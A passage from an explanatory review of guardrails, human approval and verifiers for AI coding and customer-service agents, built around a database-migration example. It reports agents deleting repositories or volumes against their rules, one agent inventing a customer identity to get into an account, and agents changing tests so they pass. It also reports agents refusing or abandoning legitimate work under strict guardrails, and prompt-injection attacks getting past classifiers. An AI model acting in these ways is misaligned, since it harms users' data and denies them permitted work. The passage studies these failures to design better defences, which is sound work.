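The cost and delay of checking depend heavily on the number of calls to an LLM. *AgentBouncer* called its LLM 7.8 times per coding task and raised the cost by 38%, or $0.0036. AgentSentinel, a similar system, made 63.7 calls and raised the cost by 364% and the time by 356%. The household-robot comparison by Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in delay between fixed rules, which added almost none, and an LLM that reasoned about every action.

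*Agent-Sentry* (2026) first applies fixed rules and a small statistical model, which settle most decisions in a few milliseconds. An LLM judges the remaining 3.1%, taking 1.2 seconds for each. A typical run contains two actions that need checking, so sending both to the LLM would add 2.4 seconds per run. The combined system adds only 0.073 seconds.

Even if the migration took 20 tool calls and each check took 5.1 seconds, checking would add less than two minutes to a job that takes more than six hours. That delay is too short to justify leaving the deletion unchecked, though delay is a serious objection when an agent makes hundreds of quick calls.

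A slow check can increase the time between testing a fact and using it. If there is one customer change a minute on average, there is an 8% chance that one occurs during a 5.1-second check. A guardrail should therefore consult the LLM first and compare the two databases last.

### When coding agents verify their work

More checking can also improve the agent's work enough to offset part of the resources it uses. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work, using seven models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. The harness is the software that runs the model, gives it tools and decides when its work is finished.

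The experiment compared four arrangements. In the first three, the harness either told the agent at the start to verify its work, reminded it during execution, or stopped it at completion and sent it back to check. In the fourth, a separate, cheaper model, the critic, examined the finished work. The critic could run its own tests but not change anything, and the agent then made any repairs.

| Intervention | Accuracy change, Terminal-Bench | Accuracy change, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
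|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 times | 0.93–0.94 times |
| Reminders during execution | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 times | 0.85–0.89 times |
| Gates at completion | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 times* | 1.48–1.56 times* |
| Independent critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 times | 1.00–1.04 times |

*Only for gates that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish.

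The accuracy figures are averages over the seven models, and the ranges cover the different designs within each row. Reminders sometimes lowered the cost because the agents wrote less. Gates that rejected the work were expensive because the agent resumed the task, often for a dozen or more extra steps. The critic gave the largest gains on Terminal-Bench for much less money. On SWE-bench, its best result was only 0.4 points above the best gate's.

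Who did the checking therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as when they did it. In one task, an agent tested its own program for reading log files and declared it finished. The critic then tried a case the agent had not thought of, a line with the date before the internet address. The program failed, and the agent fixed it.

These results concern correctness, not safety. The critic reviewed finished work in a disposable environment, so it could send a faulty program back for repair. That review would not have helped if an agent had already deleted the only copy of a database. None of the 17 designs reviewed a plan before the first action.

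Verification can require actions that themselves cause damage. One agent with instructions to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which removed part of the system it was supposed to deliver. The same model passed the task without those instructions. Similarly, an agent that tests its backup by restoring it over the live database could cause the loss it was trying to rule out. A critic without permission to change the work avoids this danger.

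### Auto mode in Claude Code

Human attention is harder to obtain than computation. By default, Claude Code used to prompt users to approve individual actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier checks tool calls and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

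According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the user's own permission rules apply first, except for rules so broad that they would allow almost any program to run. The classifier then judges the action, sometimes with extra information. For example, it receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public before an upload. It is designed never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user has asked for it. Separate probes look for hidden instructions in the material Claude reads.

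When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Anthropic compared the classifier with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

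The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the figures in the report, we can work out how often they agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

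The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine ones. People are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were, because the testers had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocks safe actions, which a company also needs to know.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did.

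Two outside firms ran further tests. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But on average only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so this result is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

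### Why people reject plans

In the report, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests, which also seems to favour plan review.

A higher rejection rate for plans than for permission requests doesn't show that people catch more hazards in plans. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, takes a clumsy route or leaves out a feature, or to ask for a revision. A user could reject 39% of plans for these reasons and still approve every dangerous one. Most permission requests are probably for safe commands, so even a perfect reviewer would reject few of them.

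The difference suggests that users read plans more closely. To find out whether they also notice hazards in plans, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in them, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among permission requests.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Even so, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each call by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure.

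### Spending attention where it helps

Asking people about fewer actions could make their answers more useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of reviewer fatigue that a guardrail can make an agent less safe by sending more actions to a person. The figures from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough estimate of when filtering helps. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, a filter that keeps the reviewer fresh does better than asking about everything only if it passes on more than about 30% of the dangerous commands.

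The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain anything. For the migration, "delete the database that two applications still use" would be a better request than the raw command.

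Users can also save attention by deciding in advance what an agent may do, but they may put the decision off. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

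| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The rules gave the least protection. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer, but the study cannot establish the reason. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time needed to set them.

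In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the weakness was in the users' answers rather than the model's detection. The third group set general rules and had no plan to read, so its result is stronger evidence against vague advance permission than against plan review.

### People in planning and in execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. In its experiment, 248 people used an LLM agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old.

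| Participants could change | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither plan nor actions | 54% |
| The actions only | 53% |
| The plan only | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These averages do not differ reliably, but the effect of editing varied by task. Three of the original plans were good, and participants who could edit them made them worse on average. One of the three flawed plans put two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing helped with that plan, but only 10% to 13% of participants who could edit it got a correct result.

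Involving participants in execution helped most when the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly. In a task to arrange a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could correct its actions succeeded in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

People were also poor at recognising a bad plan. Among participants who could not edit the three flawed plans, only 3% to 21%, depending on the task and group, said they did not trust the plan to give a correct result. The plans were tidy and covered most of the request, which probably made them convincing. Taking part in either stage increased mental effort and lowered participants' confidence, without making their trust more accurate.

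The experiment measured whether the agent did the task correctly, so it does not show how many hazards people would notice at each stage. But it weakens the assumption that a person who reads a whole plan will find its faults. For the migration, a reviewer might do better if asked a specific question, such as whether a backup will exist when the deletion runs, than if simply asked to approve the four-line plan.

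### How developers divide their attention

Professional users have similar difficulties. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could be due to chance.

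Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. Respondents who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less closely.

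The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers who were not a representative sample of developers, but it still helps explain why developers run short of attention. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

The answers also help explain why users reject so many plans. The most common reason for stepping in, mentioned by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

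When asked where an agent should stop and check with them, 65% of respondents chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose unclear instructions. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted it to stop when it departed from its original plan, compared with 34% of the others. In the migration, an agent that followed these preferences would check before the switch, the deletion and any step not in the approved plan.

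## What happens after a check fails

Suppose the check before the deletion finds that the backup is gone. The application already uses the new database, and the old one still exists. The agent, its guardrail or an engineer must now choose among five main responses.

| Response | In the migration | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block and let the agent try again | The guardrail blocks the deletion and the agent proposes something else | The guardrail may miss the danger in the next proposal |
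| Repair the plan | The agent adds a new backup before the deletion | The steps it keeps may no longer be safe |
| Replan | The agent makes a new plan from the current state | Nobody has reviewed the new plan |
| Ask a person | The agent waits for an engineer | The wait may do harm, or the engineer may approve without looking closely |
| Stop | Both databases stay as they are | The current state may itself be unsafe |

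Retrying after a denial works if the agent finds a safer way to do the task, as Codex did after four of the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot. But each attempt is another chance for the guardrail to miss an unsafe action. If it misses 10% of unsafe actions and the agent proposes three different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, assuming the misses are independent. The chance is lower if the guardrail detects the same danger each time, and higher if the agent learns from each denial how to word the next request. Codex and Claude Code both reduce this risk by limiting the number of denials.

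### Stopping halfway

Whether it is safe to stop after a failed check depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent pauses customer changes before it compares the two databases, and lifts the pause after the switch. If the comparison fails and the agent stops there, the pause stays in place.

| Where the agent stops | What it leaves behind | Safe to leave overnight? |
|---|---|---|
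| After the backup, or during the copy | The old database is in use and intact | Yes, if the backup is private |
| After the pause begins, before the switch | Customers cannot change their records | No |
| Halfway through the switch | Some of the application's servers use the old database and others the new one | No |
| After the switch, with the pause lifted | The new database is in use and the old one is intact | Yes |
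| Halfway through the deletion | Part of the old database is gone | Only if the backup works |

Stopping halfway through the switch is especially bad if customers can make changes. One server may save a new address in the new database while another still reads from the old database, and the longer this lasts, the more records differ. Finishing the switch or reversing it would be safer than stopping. A guardrail should therefore run its checks before the switch begins and then let the agent complete it.

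The pause is easier to handle because the agent can lift it before stopping. If the application still uses the old database at that point, the copy will become outdated, so the agent has to update the copy and compare the databases again before resuming.

Stopping early cannot break one of Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* conditions, but it can leave a *restore* condition false. For each *restore* condition, the developer needs to define a clean-up action that runs before the agent halts. The guardrail has to allow that action, so it can't block every call after an alarm.

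Asking a person raises the same problem, because the agent has to stop at some point in its plan to wait for the answer. If the engineer may not answer until morning, the agent should ask before it pauses customer changes.

### Repairing the old plan or making a new one

If the agent is to continue, it can change the old plan or plan again from the current state. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that changing the old plan is no easier in the worst case, even though most of the work is already done.

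Repairing a plan made of STRIPS actions can be defined as a yes-or-no question. Given a plan for an old problem, a new problem and a number k, is there a plan for the new problem that keeps at least k steps of the old one? If k is 0, the question is whether the new problem has a solution at all, so repair is at least as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method is fast in every case.

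Repairing a plan can be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler found a type of planning problem that a computer can solve quickly from scratch, but finding a plan that keeps enough of the old steps is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. This holds even when only one fact about the starting state has changed, as when a backup disappears. The extra difficulty comes from having to keep as much of the old plan as possible, so a planner can avoid it by using the old plan only as a hint and dropping whatever doesn't fit.

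In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared plan repair with replanning in experiments. Their repair method, built on an existing planner called LPG, kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could also find the new plan faster. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which concern the worst case. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), Fox and colleagues borrowed the word "stability" from control theory to describe how similar a new plan is to the old one.

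Speed matters less for the migration, because an LLM can write another four-line plan in seconds. The better argument for repairing the old plan is that somebody has already reviewed it. Nebel and Koehler concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if abandoning a planned step has a drawback. Here the drawback is the extra time an engineer spends on review. If the agent changes one line, the engineer may only have to read that line and check how it affects the others, rather than review a whole new plan.

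### When a revised plan needs another review

Fox and colleagues measured stability by counting the actions that differ. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the distance between them is:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

The first term counts the actions removed and the second counts those added. If a plan contains the same action twice, each occurrence counts separately.

Suppose the backup disappears after the copy, when the rest of the approved plan is "switch, delete". The agent could revise it in several ways:

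| Revised plan | Removed | Added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, switch, delete | Nothing | Back up | 1 |
| Archive, switch, truncate | Delete | Archive, truncate | 3 |
| Switch, delete another team's database | Delete the old database | Delete the other database | 2 |
| Ten read-only comparisons, switch, delete | Nothing | Ten comparisons | 10 |
| Delete, switch | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

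The first revision repeats an approved step and restores the missing protection. The second archives the old records and then truncates the old database (empties its tables without removing them). Its distance of 3 correctly indicates that the engineer has more to read, although the plan may be no more dangerous than the first.

The other three revisions show the measure's weakness. Ten harmless comparisons give the largest distance, while deleting another team's database gives only 2. Putting the deletion before the switch gives 0 because the measure ignores order, even though this change would leave the application connected to a deleted database. A company that required a new review only above a distance of 5 would review the comparisons and let both dangerous plans proceed without review.

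Distance is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a reviewer has to read, but a poor test of whether a review is necessary. Automatic rules can cheaply check every revised plan. A person should review it again if any of these is true:

- The revision adds an irreversible action or changes what one acts on.
- It removes or moves a step that an irreversible action relies on.
- It requires access that the original plan did not need.
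- The check failed because something the reviewer had assumed turned out to be false.

The last condition can apply even if the plan hasn't changed. If the agent discovers a second application that uses the old database, the plan is still "switch, delete", but the engineer approved it believing that only one application used that database.

Under these rules, the agent can make a new backup in the same private folder without asking. If that folder is full and the agent needs access to another, a person has to approve the change. The distance is 1 in both cases, but the second folder might be public.

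The agent should also compare each revision with the last plan that a person approved, rather than with the previous revision. Otherwise it could make ten small changes, none of which triggers a review, and end up with a plan that nobody has approved.

### Dead ends

Repair and replanning both require that a workable plan still exists. In planning, a dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. The safety equivalent is a state in which every course of action, including stopping, is unsafe.

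Failing to reach the goal may be harmless. If the new server is full and the company cannot get more space, the migration cannot finish, but the old database still works and the agent can stop safely. The situation is worse if the agent has deleted the old database, the backup is gone and the new copy turns out to be incomplete, because no new plan can recover the missing records.

An agent that replans only after something goes wrong can do badly when dead ends, states from which it can no longer reach the goal, are common. *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) sets out the conditions under which this happens, and the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains them informally. There must be more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end that the agent can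 make more or less likely by choosing between actions that could each still lead to the goal.

In their example, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without the ladder takes fewer steps but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A simple replanner assumes that every action has its most likely result, so it treats the climb as certain to succeed. It chooses the climb because it is shorter, and it can't replan after a fatal fall.

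FF-Replan, a planner that makes a new plan whenever an action has an unexpected result, won the probabilistic part of the 2004 International Planning Competition. One problem was stacking blocks, where the worst accident was dropping a block. Replanning works well there because the robot can pick the block up again.

A planner can account for the risk by giving each possible result a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability. The route with the lowest total penalty is the most probable one. The certain rescue has a penalty of 0 and the successful climb has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, so the planner calls for help. This method solves the roof problem but can fail on others, because the most probable single route may not belong to the strategy with the best overall chance of success.

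Sometimes no strategy avoids every dead end. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that this is common when actions can fail or resources are limited. A planner can then try to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, but this is the wrong aim for safety if a harmless stop and a lost database count as equally bad failures.

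In the migration, the guardrail should check for dead ends before each irreversible action. Before the deletion, it should check how the company could recover if the new copy proved faulty. If recovery would mean restoring a backup, the agent needs a backup that works. The company can also remove the dead end by making the action reversible, for instance by taking the old database offline for a week before deleting it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the same effect.

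### The verifier tax

The easiest response to design is to block an unsafe action and let the agent try again. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well this works on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which another LLM plays the customer.

The experiment tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call. One verifier applied general criteria, and the other also had specific safety rules. Both gave reasons for a rejection, and the agent could then revise its proposal. Every combination ran three times, for a total of 2,970 complete runs.

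In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed and the second is the safe success rate:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
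| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. Sah and colleagues contrast this with the rate at which the verifier blocked unsafe actions, which reached 94.1% for GPT-OSS on retail tasks. They describe that rate as a share of episodes in their introduction and conclusion, but define it as a share of unsafe proposals in their results section. Under the second definition, a verifier that blocks 16 of an agent's 17 unsafe proposals in one run has blocked 94% of them, but the run is still unsafe.

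Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. This is probably not the full explanation, because the first column of the table shows that safe success was just as low without a verifier. For GLM on airline tasks, it rose from 0.7% without a verifier to about 5% with one. The agents were mostly unsafe without verifiers, and adding verifiers made little difference. Dantas and colleagues also caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

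The verifiers missed many violations, and GPT-OSS still completed about 140 retail tasks unsafely with one in place. More than 93% of its retail violations involved invented data, such as a made-up customer name. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345 and got into an account. A verifier might well have allowed this search, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues suggest having a program check that each identifier came from an earlier tool result, but they did not test this.

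The study's recovery rates after an intervention range from 21% on airline tasks to almost zero in retail. Across all the runs with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when the verifier had rejected something and no tool had returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither had happened. A rejection therefore made little difference to whether the agent finished, and recovery was low mainly because these models rarely completed any task. The lowest figure for GPT-OSS in retail comes from only three safety rejections.

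If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the agent's last proposal ran anyway, so the experiment did not directly test a verifier that always blocks the proposals it rejects. A rejected proposal ran in only 28 episodes. When Sah and colleagues counted those episodes as failures, only one task changed from success to failure, so this rule cannot explain most of the unsafe successes.

The "tax" is clearer. The arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes) and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model. Some of this increase came from the planner, so the figures overstate how much verification alone adds.

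Much better results are possible with other models and methods, as Soteria's results on airline tasks show.

### Telling the agent what to do instead

Sah and colleagues' verifiers also gave reasons, so an explanation alone is not enough. The guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (June 2026) can let an action proceed, refuse a task that is harmful as a whole, or return "update" when a legitimate task has picked up an unsafe part. A simple block treats the last two cases alike.

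Suppose a web page that the migration agent reads contains a hidden instruction to send the backup to an outside address. A guardrail that only blocks might end the migration. An "update" would instead have the agent skip the upload and continue the copy. The guardrail then checks the revised action. If it approves none of three revisions, the tool does not run and the task ends. In the tests, one more round was enough for 93.4% of updates, and 2.5% reached the limit.

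The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make these decisions, using examples labelled with the right response. They tested it with four agents on Agent Security Bench, where attackers added instructions either to the user's request or to a tool's results. The averages were:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
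| Same process, guardrail model without the training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Same process, trained guardrail | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The second row shows that the chance to revise did not help much when the guardrail usually led the agent to refuse. Training the guardrail to use "update" more than doubled the share of tasks completed, but it also let nearly twice as many attacks succeed. For an irreversible action such as the deletion, a company might prefer the stricter guardrail.

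The 68.6% may include runs that completed the user's task but also carried out the attack, so it is not a safe success rate. The gain in task completion was also much smaller for GPT-5.1 when the attack came through a tool's results. Attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%, but task completion rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%, because this agent usually finished its task even without a guardrail. The tasks typically needed just two tool calls, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that must recover halfway through a long job.

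Advice can also come before the agent makes a mistake. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, September 2026) turns records of coding agents' past failures into instructions for later tasks. Each instruction specifies when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, if a test reveals a bug, the agent should not change the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. It should fix the program and run the test again.

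Dai and Wang derived 15 sets of such instructions from 461 recorded failures. The agent loads only the sets relevant to its current work. Dai and Wang tested the method on 100 other tasks, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did every task three times with the instructions and three times without.

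| Share of 300 runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Contained an abnormal action, such as exceeding the task's scope | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Did everything correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

With AgentGuard, the agent behaved much better and more often did everything correctly, at an extra cost of only 2.5%. The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the increase in abandoned work is too large for that. It shows that an agent can avoid a danger and still fail to return to the rest of its task. The reviewers could tell which runs had used AgentGuard, which may have influenced their judgments. All the runs used the same code repository, so the results may not carry over to other projects.

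AgentGuard adds text to the agent's instructions and blocks nothing, so the experiment did not test recovery after a block. The added text is more like the rules in PocketOS's prompts, which the agent broke when it deleted the volume. An instruction such as "if a login fails, report it and do not look for another credential" might have prevented that accident by giving the agent a safe alternative. But in 33 of Dai and Wang's 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally at least once both with and without the added instructions.
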